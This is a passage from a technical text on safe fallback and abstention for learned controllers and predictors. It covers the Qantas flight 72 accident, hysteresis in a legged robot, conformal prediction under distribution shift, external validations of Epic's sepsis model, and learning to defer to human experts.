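The language model is slow, so the designers measure the longest delay they expect, say *K* time steps. From the moment of the anomaly, the controller gives only commands that keep the drone able, for *K* steps, to continue its mission or reach any of the available recovery sets. The drone resumes its normal plan if the model's answer is "harmless", and can still carry out a fallback if the answer names one.

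Confirmation can therefore take longer if the machine uses that time to stay recoverable, for example by slowing down. A false alarm then leads to a few seconds of caution instead of an aborted mission. The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within *K* steps, which is a risky assumption when the drone reaches the model over a mobile network. AESOP may also resume normal operation when it shouldn't, because it relies on the language model's answer, which can be wrong. Returning to normal operation after the fallback has finished is harder, and this design doesn't solve that problem either.

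### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 switched to its fallback immediately, but the way it switched back was faulty. This account follows the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack. Its flight control computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two deviated significantly from the others, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single brief spike well.

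At 37,000 feet, the first unit began to send repeated spikes and labelled them as valid. Two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The first made the computers hold the memorised value. The second was present when the hold ended, and the computers treated it as valid data, as FlightGlobal explained. They commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less violently. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

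The two other units worked normally throughout, so the computers had the data they needed. But the hold ended when a timer ran out, whether or not the first unit had recovered. Normal readings between spikes did not show that it had recovered either, because the fault continued until someone switched the unit off. The fault had probably begun when the unit's processor started labelling the value of one measurement as another.

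According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for values that oscillate. If the check finds a problem, the computers reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Engineers call a switch that stays in its new position *latching*. Latching makes sense here because two good units remain and the flight will end within hours. The redesigned 737 MAX software also latches when its two vanes disagree. Latching is harder to justify in an insulin pump, because one false alarm might leave the wearer on the preset rate for days.

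An old plan is usually a better fallback than an old value, because it includes what should happen next. The controller in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) generates a batch of plans at each step and checks them against the safety limits. If none passes after a few more attempts, it applies the next command of its previous plan. This works as long as the obstacles haven't moved and the machine has followed the plan. As on the A330, the designer must also decide what happens when the stored commands run out.

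### Why three alarms in a row can mean little

A common way to suppress false alarms is a confirmation count, which makes the system switch only after several alarms in a row. Suppose the pump's monitor raises a false alarm at 1% of time steps. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row starting at any given step would be about 0.01³, or one in a million. At 288 steps a day, this would happen about once every ten years.

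False alarms are seldom independent, because whatever caused the first, such as an unannounced meal, usually still has an effect five minutes later. Suppose that after one false alarm the next step has a 50% chance of another, while the overall rate stays at 1%. Half of the alarms then begin a new run, and a quarter of those runs last for at least three steps:

288 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.36 a day

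The wearer now gets a confirmed false alarm about every three days instead of every ten years, although the monitor's false alarm rate per step is the same. A designer should therefore estimate how often confirmed false alarms occur by counting runs of alarms in recorded data, never by multiplying the per-step rate by itself.

Waiting for three alarms also adds ten minutes to the pump's detection time. That may be acceptable for a slow drift, but not for a false reading that leads to a large dose within one step. The pump can respond in stages instead. It can limit the dose at the first alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and wait until the third to switch to the preset rate and wake the wearer.

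Counting consecutive alarms can also miss a fault like the Qantas spikes, because each correct value between the false ones resets the count, which may never reach three. A rule that requires, for example, three alarms among the last 20 readings would detect such a fault, because it still counts alarms that are separated by correct values. The oscillation check in the A330's new software serves the same purpose.

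### Hysteresis in a robot that learns to walk blind

Near the threshold, small changes in the score can make a system switch back and forth. Hysteresis prevents this by using two thresholds, a strict one for returning to the model and a looser one for leaving it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, use it in a four-legged robot that walks and jumps with the help of a depth camera. A small network, the gate, scores how trustworthy the camera's view is, from 0 to 1. The robot stops using the camera when the score falls below 0.5 and starts again only when it reaches 0.8. With illustrative scores, the effect looks like this:

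| Time step | Gate score | One threshold at 0.5 | Two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | camera | camera |
| 2 | 0.60 | camera | camera |
| 3 | 0.45 | blind | blind |
| 4 | 0.55 | camera | blind |
| 5 | 0.48 | blind | blind |
| 6 | 0.70 | camera | blind |
| 7 | 0.82 | camera | camera |

The single threshold switches four times and the pair only twice. With the pair, the robot walks without the camera for longer, which is a loss only if the camera was fine.

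Blind walking works as a fallback because the robot has learned it. Wang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" controller in simulation with an exact map of the ground, hiding the map at random times so that the teacher also learned to walk using only measurements of its own joints and movement. They then trained a "student" controller, which had a depth camera instead of the map, to imitate the teacher. They corrupted some of the camera images during this training, and for those images the student learned to imitate what the teacher did without the map. The gate learned from the same examples to tell corrupted images from clean ones.

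They then compared three versions in simulation, with image faults stronger than those in training. The figures are success rates over 100 runs on each kind of ground.

| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never learned to walk blind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blind walking, no gate | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
| Blind walking and gate | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

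Most of the improvement comes from training the fallback, and the gate adds 4 to 22 percentage points. This fits the case for choosing the fallback first, because even a perfect gate would not have helped a robot that could not walk without its camera.

On the real robot, the team covered the camera, shone a torch into it, waved a mirror in front of it, and used software to add blur, noise and missing data. The robot kept walking in nearly all of these tests. It sometimes failed on stairs under strong motion blur, succeeding in three of five attempts at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second.

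All of these tests were on ground that a robot can cross by feel. Even with practice, a robot cannot sense the far side of a gap with its feet, so if it loses its camera just before a jump, it has no good fallback, however quickly the gate closes. The jumps also show why the gate does not rely on the robot's uncertainty alone. Over a gap, the edge leaves the camera's view and the predicted variance rises sharply, even though the camera is working. A threshold on that variance could make the robot switch to blind walking in mid-air. The gate uses the variance as one of its inputs, and in separate tests it stayed open during jumps with a clear view.

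### Minimum dwell time

A minimum dwell time keeps the system in each mode for a set period after every switch. This limits how often the system switches when the score swings too widely for hysteresis to prevent repeated switching. It also guards against instability, which can result from switching too fast between two controllers even if each is stable by itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that each switch can increase the error by half, because the new controller starts from an awkward state, and that either controller then reduces the error by 10% a second. If the system switches every two seconds, each cycle multiplies the error by 1.5 × 0.9² = 1.215, so after ten switches the error is seven times as large. If it waits four seconds between switches, the factor is 1.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.98, and the error slowly shrinks.

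The A330's hold of 1.2 seconds was in effect a dwell time, and the accident shows that a dwell time guarantees only a pause. The Simplex design for the delivery robot therefore tests the robot's state instead of using a timer. The verified controller keeps control until the robot is well inside a small region around the path, where a mathematical proof shows that the robot's error will keep shrinking. An additional setting makes the robot go deeper into this region before the verified controller hands control back. In simulation, values of 80%, 90% and 100% of the region made no systematic difference. The design already has plenty of hysteresis, because the robot leaves the learned controller far from the path and returns to it close to the path.

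This test shows that the robot is back in a good position, but not that the learned controller has recovered. If the controller is still faulty, it will steer away from the path again and the monitor will have to interrupt it again. The robot stays safe because the monitor checks every command. A system that abstains because of a bad sensor can't rely on this protection, since it may be judging its position by the same sensor. Before it switches back to the learned controller, it needs evidence that the input is reliable again as well as evidence that the state is safe.

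### Returning to a learned controller in a system that changes

Particle accelerators need to switch back to the learned controller often, because their conditions drift constantly and a fallback that stayed on once triggered would soon make the learned controller pointless. In Saxena and Scheinker's accelerator simulation, the trial-and-error search takes over whenever the beam's distance from the training data is above a threshold, and it hands control back to the learned controller when the distance is no longer above it.

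With one threshold and no dwell time, such a rule is likely to switch to the fallback and back repeatedly. Familiar beam profiles mostly had distances of about 2 to 4, and those with the magnet farthest from its usual place had distances of about 5 to 6. If the magnet moves gradually, the distance will stay between these ranges for a long time, and a little measurement noise will be enough to push it across the threshold in either direction.

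Hysteresis alone would not solve a deeper problem, which is that the monitor measures only the beam, and the beam depends on which controller is in charge. If the search succeeds, the beam becomes smooth again and the distance may fall below the threshold, although the magnet is still in the wrong place. The learned controller would then take over, spoil the beam and be replaced by the search again. Saxena and Scheinker report how the distance rises as the magnet moves, but not how the beam behaves under repeated switching, so their results cannot rule out this cycle. To prevent it, an operator could calculate the learned controller's settings while the search is still in charge, and switch back only if those settings would also give a good beam.

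An abrupt switch also jolts the machine if the two controllers' commands are very different. Saxena and Scheinker start the fallback's search from the learned controller's last settings, which smooths the switch to the fallback. When control returns to the learned controller, its values for all 22 magnets may be quite different, and limiting how fast each magnet's setting can change would make the change more gradual.

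A system can also blend the two commands, applying (1 − *σ*) × model + *σ* × fallback and raising *σ* from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. But an average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the model steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the fallback steers 10 degrees right, an equal blend drives straight into it. This also makes blended controllers hard to verify. Wang and colleagues rejected blending for a different reason. Their walking controller had trained only with the terrain information fully present or fully absent, so a half-strength signal would itself have been an unfamiliar input.

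For the insulin pump, a smooth return to the model depends mostly on accurate records of recent insulin doses and glucose readings. For example, if the preset rate delivers 1 unit during an hour on the fallback and the model's records omit it, the model may command that unit again. A forecaster that reads the last hour of glucose should not resume using an hour of readings from a faulty sensor, even if the newest reading is correct.

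A reasonable rule for the pump, again with illustrative numbers, would switch to the preset rate when the anomaly score exceeds 8. It would switch back once the score has stayed below 5 for an hour and a finger-stick reading agrees with the sensor. The finger-stick check matters more than the hour's wait, because a sensor with a constant error can have a low score indefinitely. If the monitor triggers again soon after a return, that suggests a lasting fault, so the pump should stay on the preset rate and prompt the wearer to replace the sensor.

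## When calibration fails because conditions have changed

The thresholds of 8 and 5 in the pump's switching rule would come from recorded data, as would the glucose model, its predicted variance and the stored examples used to compute a distance score. Because engineers fit the model and its monitor to the same past data, a change in the wearer, the sensor or the hospital can make both wrong at once.

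### Changed inputs, changed relations and sensor drift

Suppose the pump's 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 24 mg/dL, and 80% of the calibration data came from hours of rest and 20% from hours of physical activity. The interval contains 97% of the true values at rest and 62% during activity, so its average coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%. These figures are illustrative.

The wearer now starts training for a marathon, and active hours rise to 60%. The interval coverage falls to 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 62% = 76%, which means 69 misses a day instead of 29. The forecasts for each kind of hour are as good as before, but active hours, which are harder to predict, have become more common. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. It also affects the monitor. If the monitor raises a false alarm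 at 0.5% of resting steps and 5% of active ones, false alarms rise from four a day to nine.

An infection changes the relation between the inputs and future glucose. The body responds less to insulin, so the same glucose history and dose now lead to glucose 20 mg/dL higher than before. If the forecast errors at rest and during activity each follow a normal distribution, the interval now contains only 61% of the true values. A monitor that examines only the inputs has little to detect, because the histories can look ordinary, and the members of an ensemble will all produce the same outdated forecast.

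Sensor drift is even harder to notice. Once the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, the forecasts and the later readings that the pump compares them with are both about 20 mg/dL too high.

| Change | Interval coverage measured by the sensor | Interval coverage of true glucose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| More active hours | 76% | 76% |
| Infection | 61% | 61% |
| Sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high | 90% | 61% |

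An insulin pump that tracked how often its predictions were wrong would probably detect the infection within a day, but it could not detect the drifted sensor without an independent measurement, such as a finger-stick reading.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, also defines label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. A hospital might admit more patients with sepsis whose symptoms are no different from before. If an alarm detects 60% of sepsis cases and falsely flags 12% of other patients, 28% of its alarms would be correct when 7.1% of patients have sepsis, but only 10% would be correct when 2.2% have it.

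### Calibration before and after a shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early, large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on progressively altered inputs. For two of the image sets, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths.

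One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the number using held-out data so that stated confidence matches accuracy. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and slightly distorted images, but the calibration error rose sharply as the distortion increased. On the advertising data, where the researchers replaced some categories at random, the corrected probabilities were worse than the uncorrected ones. Good calibration on held-out data therefore did not predict good calibration after the data changed.

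Every method got worse as the shift grew, but ensembles degraded least on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come only from their size. Another method did best on handwritten digits, and dropout overtook ensembles by one measure on the most heavily altered advertising data.

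Calibration can also fail in forecasting when conditions change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) report in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that, on records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. Unfamiliar data may also explain part of the miscalibration of time-series foundation models, although the 2026 test of 14 such models cannot separate this effect from poor calibration in general.

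In control, a change in conditions can cause an accident within seconds. Sinha and colleagues simulated 20 taxi runs using their clear-weather runway network with no fallback, and started rain 20 seconds into each run. The position estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

Abstaining can offset part of the effect of a shift. In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a model that uses a patient's first day in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Conformal calibration gives a set of possible outcomes, and the model flags the patient for a doctor unless the set contains exactly one. They calibrated the model at one Boston hospital and applied it to a database from 208 US hospitals, where 93 of the 103 input features had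 a significantly different distribution. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Measure, at 90% confidence | Boston hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged for review | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Wrong predictions, as a share of all patients | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Wrong predictions, as a share of unflagged patients | 14.8% | 19.2% |

The model abstained more often on unfamiliar patients, as it should. The error rate for all patients hardly moved, but that rate counts no errors for flagged patients. For a doctor who relies on the model's answers, the relevant figure is the selective risk in the last row, which rose by almost a third. Yang and colleagues also compare these results with the same model's error rates when it cannot abstain, which are 34.6% and 43.8%. This is a weak baseline, since predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong for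 only about 17% of the patients in either group.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose commercial alert was a comparison for COMPOSER, supplies hundreds of US hospitals with a model that calculates a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

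Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives an explanation for the gap other than distribution shift. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question. Much of the drop may therefore come from the new definition of the outcome rather than from different patients.

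Other evidence does suggest that the model's performance depends on the patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from University of Michigan IHPI, summarises a comparison of hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside evaluations of the first version.

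Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It outperformed the first version at all four. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

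| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Correct alarms | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The third column directly measures how badly a threshold can transfer. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have received more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Tuning the model locally did not remove the need for a local threshold.

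The last two columns concern abstention. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The evaluation left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without a blood count. These patients got no warning, so they are counted as missed in the final column, which multiplies the 60% by the share of cases that remained. By this measure, the model caught 42% of all cases at Michigan. The abstention rule is sensible, but its effect varies with how fast each hospital draws and analyses blood, which does not depend on the model.

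Even the AUC depends on who arrives at the hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured an AUC of 0.89 for the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75. Over two thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended in discharge, and sepsis was rare among them, so most were probably easy to rank. A hospital with fewer such visits could measure a much lower AUC for the same model.

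### Reweighting old data

Weighted conformal prediction, the oldest of the repairs, keeps the calibration data but gives more weight to cases that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. The weight *w*(*x*) of an input is its likelihood ratio, or how common it is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the calibration data. For the marathon trainee, the weight is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 for a resting hour and 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 for an active hour.

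Each calibration error then counts for

*p*(*i*) = *w*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of all calibration weights + *w*(*x*))

where *x* is the new input. The new case's own share, *w*(*x*) divided by the same total, counts as an infinitely large error because nobody knows its error yet. The interval extends to the smallest error at which the shares add up to 90%. In the example, it widens from ±24 to about ±38 mg/dL, which restores 90% interval coverage for the new mix of hours. If a single new input carries more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide, and the pump should abstain.

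Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using 5,000 random splits. They created a shift by picking some kinds of test case more often than others. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 82.2% of the shifted outcomes, and weighted ones contained 90.8%. In practice the likelihood ratio is unknown, so they also estimated it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of being new, the weight is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Intervals weighted this way contained 91.0% of the shifted outcomes.

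This result is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The data had five input variables, and one of the two classifiers could represent the artificial shift exactly. The ratio becomes much harder to estimate as the number of input values grows, and an hour of glucose readings has 12 values while a camera image has thousands. Barber and colleagues add that this kind of weighting can lose the guarantee even when the data have not shifted.

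Weighting also makes the calibration set smaller in effect. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

*n*(effective) = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

With 80 resting cases of weight 0.5 and 20 active ones of weight 3, the formula above gives 100² ÷ 200 = 50, so half of the information is lost. The coverage from any single calibration set then varies more around the 90% target. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses this by requiring a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set an engineer has. In one of its examples, a tiny group of inputs becomes 21 times as common while the rest barely change. A bound that uses only the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although by the formula above less than a quarter of the information is lost. Such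 a crude bound can make intervals too wide to use.

Whatever the bound, weighting requires two conditions. First, the relation between input and outcome must not have changed, so weighting doesn't correct for the infection or the drifting sensor. Second, the calibration data must contain every kind of input that can now occur. If no wearer exercised during calibration, for example, there are no active hours to give a weight of 3. *KMM-CP* (2026) also states this second condition for its version of the method.

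Barber and colleagues allow any kind of change, provided that it is small. The engineer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually giving recent cases more weight. If the cases are independent, the interval coverage falls short of its target by at most

2 × (sum of *w*(*i*) × *d*(*i*)) ÷ (1 + sum of *w*(*i*))

where *d*(*i*) is the total variation distance between old case *i* and the new one, the same measure of shift as in the guarantee for Fallback-Safe MPC. Suppose a manufacturer has one independent case from each of the last 99 days, and conditions move by 0.2 percentage points a day (illustrative figures). The table shows what happens if each case has some fixed fraction of the weight of the next day's.

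| Weight relative to the next day's | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 19.8 points | 70.2% |
| 0.95 | 7.4 points | 82.6% |
| 0.85 | 2.3 points | 87.7%, but with an infinite interval |

Discounting older cases faster tightens the guarantee until too few cases are left. In the last row, the new case carries 15% of the total weight, so no finite interval can reach 90% coverage. On the Australian electricity data, weights that decay with age kept interval coverage close to 90%.

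The bound is a worst case, and calculating it requires knowing how fast conditions are changing. It also doesn't indicate whether the intervals will contain too few true values or too many. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge is often enough, such as knowing that change is gradual. After an abrupt change, such as a new sensor model or a move to another hospital, it may be best to give old cases no weight.

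### Adjusting the interval during operation

Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of the shift, because it reacts to misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate *α* with one that changes after every outcome:

*α*(*t* + 1) = *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*α* − err(*t*))

Here err(*t*) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and the next interval is built to contain a share 1 − *α*(*t* + 1) of outcomes. With a target of *α* = 0.1 and a step size of *γ* = 0.05, a miss lowers *α*(*t*) by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss.

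| Event | *α* for the next interval | Next interval aims to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 90% |
| Miss | 0.055 | 94.5% |
| Miss | 0.010 | 99% |
| Miss | −0.035 | everything (infinite width) |
| 7 hits | 0.000 | 100% (as wide as the largest recorded error) |
| 20 more hits | 0.100 | 90% |

The update becomes more cautious when problems arise, whereas the similar abstention-budget rule became less cautious and let the pump dose from a failed sensor. A controller cannot plan with an infinite interval, so the natural response is to abstain until the interval is finite again.

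Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% when averaged over two years. They chose the four stocks in their main figure because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

Their guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including data that the controller itself has influenced. After *T* steps, the share of misses differs from *α* by at most

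(the larger of *α*(1) and 1 − *α*(1), plus *γ*) ÷ (*γT*)

For the pump, this is 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 288) = 6.6 percentage points after one day and 0.9 points after a week. The step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used on daily stock prices would give 63 points after one day, which is too loose to be useful. A larger step adapts faster but makes the width fluctuate more.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not any particular moment. The misses come mostly at the start of a change, when the wearer most needs a correct forecast. Infinite intervals also count as hits. If the pump abstains at 40% of time steps because the interval is infinite, and misses make up 10% of all steps, the model misses on 17% (10 ÷ 60) of the steps where the pump acts. The same dilution occurs in the sepsis mortality model.

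The update also depends on outcomes arriving promptly. The outcome of each half-hour pump forecast arrives six steps later. If a sudden change makes every finite interval miss, the pump issues eight bad forecasts over 40 minutes before the interval becomes infinite, compared with three if outcomes arrived at once. By the time all eight misses have arrived, *α* has fallen to −0.26, and the pump then has no usable interval for four and three-quarter hours, even if conditions return to normal. When outcomes take days, as in predicting death in hospital, the method adapts too slowly to help current patients. If a drifting sensor supplies the outcomes, the update does not correct for the drift.

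Conformal PID control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani introduced in 2023, borrows the structure of a standard industrial controller and adjusts the width of the interval directly. With a step of 10 mg/dL, each miss widens the pump's interval by 9 on either side and each hit narrows it by 1, so three misses in a row take it from ±24 to ±51 rather than to infinity. A second term responds to an accumulated surplus of misses. A third forecasts the next error from regular patterns, such as larger errors after lunch, and can widen the interval before a miss occurs. This forecast helps with changes that repeat, but not with the first infection a wearer has while using the pump.

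Later variants of adaptive conformal inference run several step sizes at once and favour those that have recently worked best, so the designer doesn't have to guess *γ*. But they still need the true outcomes. For a failure monitor, those include failures under the new conditions, which may be few or dangerous to collect. Sinha and colleagues suggest running some trials before deploying a system in a new setting, for example before an aircraft trained on American runways taxies in Europe. Calibrating the monitor this way takes far less data than retraining the vision network.

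### How control changes its own evidence

All these repairs use new data as evidence about the world, but a controller helps produce that data. An insulin pump that works well keeps glucose near its target, so high readings become rare in its records. An engineer who recalibrates on those records has few cases from the range where a mistake would matter most.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent or cause the predicted outcome. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 200 patients, 60 of whom (30%) would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents 30 of those cases, the records will show sepsis in only 15% of the flagged patients. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk that similar patients face without treatment.

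The opposite can happen if the definition of the outcome includes what doctors do. Wong, Currey and colleagues count an infection as suspected when a patient gets both a culture and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the alarm predicted. They acknowledge that this could inflate the model's accuracy. But the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

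Dutta and colleagues avoided this loop by hiding the scores from clinicians, but another remained because doctors' suspicions affect the model's inputs. When the team kept only scores from before a patient's first order for lactate, a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall similarly for scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. The lactate result suggests that part of the model's apparent predictive ability came from scores produced after a doctor was already concerned, though the remaining patients may also be harder to tell apart.

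Abstaining also leaves a gap in the records, which show the outcomes of the model's doses only for cases that the monitor accepted. If the pump rejects a dose and glucose stays normal on the preset rate, the rejected dose may have been dangerous or good. In the ten-case pump example, an engineer who saw only the eight cases that the looser rule accepted would overrate the model and might loosen the threshold further, letting in the cases that the rule had rejected.

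The pump can recover some of the missing evidence. During a fallback period it can keep running the forecaster, feed it the doses delivered at the preset rate, and compare the forecasts with finger-stick readings. This tests the forecasts but not the doses that the model would have chosen. To test those doses, engineers need either a simulator that they can restart from the same state with and without the fallback, or a trial in which the pump ignores some alarms at random. Such a trial is defensible only where a wrong action does little harm, so it provides little evidence about alarms where a wrong action could do serious harm.

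### Testing under changed conditions

A test of calibration under shift starts with freezing the model, the monitor and the threshold. If the engineers adjust any of them after seeing the new data, they are measuring how well the system works after tuning, which is an easier test.

They can then leave out whole groups of recorded data, such as a hospital, a season, a batch of sensors or all the records of one wearer, and fit everything on the rest. Splitting the readings at random would put neighbouring readings from the same wearer in both the fitting and test data and hide the problem. In the evaluation of Epic's second version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases averaged 34 at the other three health systems but was 14 at Michigan, so a threshold set without Michigan's data would have missed many of its patients.

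The worst group deserves as much attention as the average. If 20 sites are exchangeable with the next one, the next site has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of doing worse than all of them. This reasoning covers only the kinds of differences already present among the recorded sites, so it would not cover a new drug or a new type of sensor.

Engineers can test the monitor in the same way by leaving a type of fault out of calibration. For example, they might calibrate it on detached sensors and lost signals, then check whether its miss rate holds on sensors that read too low from the start.

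Real faults are scarce, so engineers also inject artificial ones into recorded readings, such as a constant error, a slow drift, a frozen value, a delay, or isolated spikes or gaps. They vary the size and duration of each fault and use the original readings as the ground truth. This gives a miss rate and a detection time for every combination. For example, a monitor might detect a 50 mg/dL jump within ten minutes but detect a 20 mg/dL jump only half the time. The test does not cover faults that nobody thought to inject. It also cannot show how a fault would affect the wearer, because a recording does not respond to insulin. If glucose fell to 60 mg/dL in the recording, it will fall to 60 in the replay, even if the new controller would have stopped the pump an hour earlier.

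A closed-loop simulation removes that limit by calculating each new reading from the doses so far. Engineers should run the model alone, the fallback alone and the complete system from the same starting state, with the same meals and faults. The comparison shows whether abstaining reduces harm, including harm that appears hours later or comes from repeated switching. The change in conditions should begin partway through a run, so that the system has to switch while the model is in control. A simulator relies on assumptions about how the body responds to insulin. If the engineers trained the model in the same simulator, they need to vary those assumptions well beyond the training range, or the test won't include any relations that differ from those in training.

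The last test before use is a silent run at the new site, in which the system receives live data but has no effect. It shows how often the monitor would trigger and whether the forecasts are calibrated under the site's current practice, and it supplies local data for setting a new threshold. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's model this way from March to August and found no drift in performance, but that period did not include a winter, when respiratory infections are more common. A silent run also does not show how staff would respond to the alarms, since nobody receives them.

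## Handing control or judgement to people

In many systems, the people who receive the monitor's alarms are also the fallback. A system can hand over to a person in three ways. In a takeover, the person must control the machine at once, as pilots do when an autopilot disconnects. In a query, the machine sends a person a question and waits for the answer, as a driverless car does when it contacts a remote operator. In the third, the model withholds its prediction, which leaves the person with no set task. When the sepsis model COMPOSER labels an hour "indeterminate", a nurse or doctor learns only that the model has no estimate.

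### Learning to defer

A person, like any other fallback, helps only where they do better than the model. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method they called learning to defer, which trains a model on records of the person's decisions as well as the outcomes, so that it learns where handing over helps. Rejecting inputs at a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person is equally good on every input.

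Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right | *x*) > P(most probable class | *x*)

A network cannot learn this all-or-nothing choice directly, because small changes in its weights usually leave the choice, and so the number of errors, unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the network an extra output, "defer", beside its ordinary classes. For each training case it minimises

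−log *p*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *p*(defer)

where *y* is the right class, *m* is the expert's answer, and the square bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain record have sepsis, and doctors judge such patients correctly 85% of the time (illustrative figures). The loss is lowest when the outputs for "sepsis", "no sepsis" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 85, or 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" is the largest output, so the doctor decides. If doctors are right only 60% of the time, "sepsis" gets 44% and "defer" 38%, so the model makes the prediction, although its uncertainty about sepsis is the same as before.

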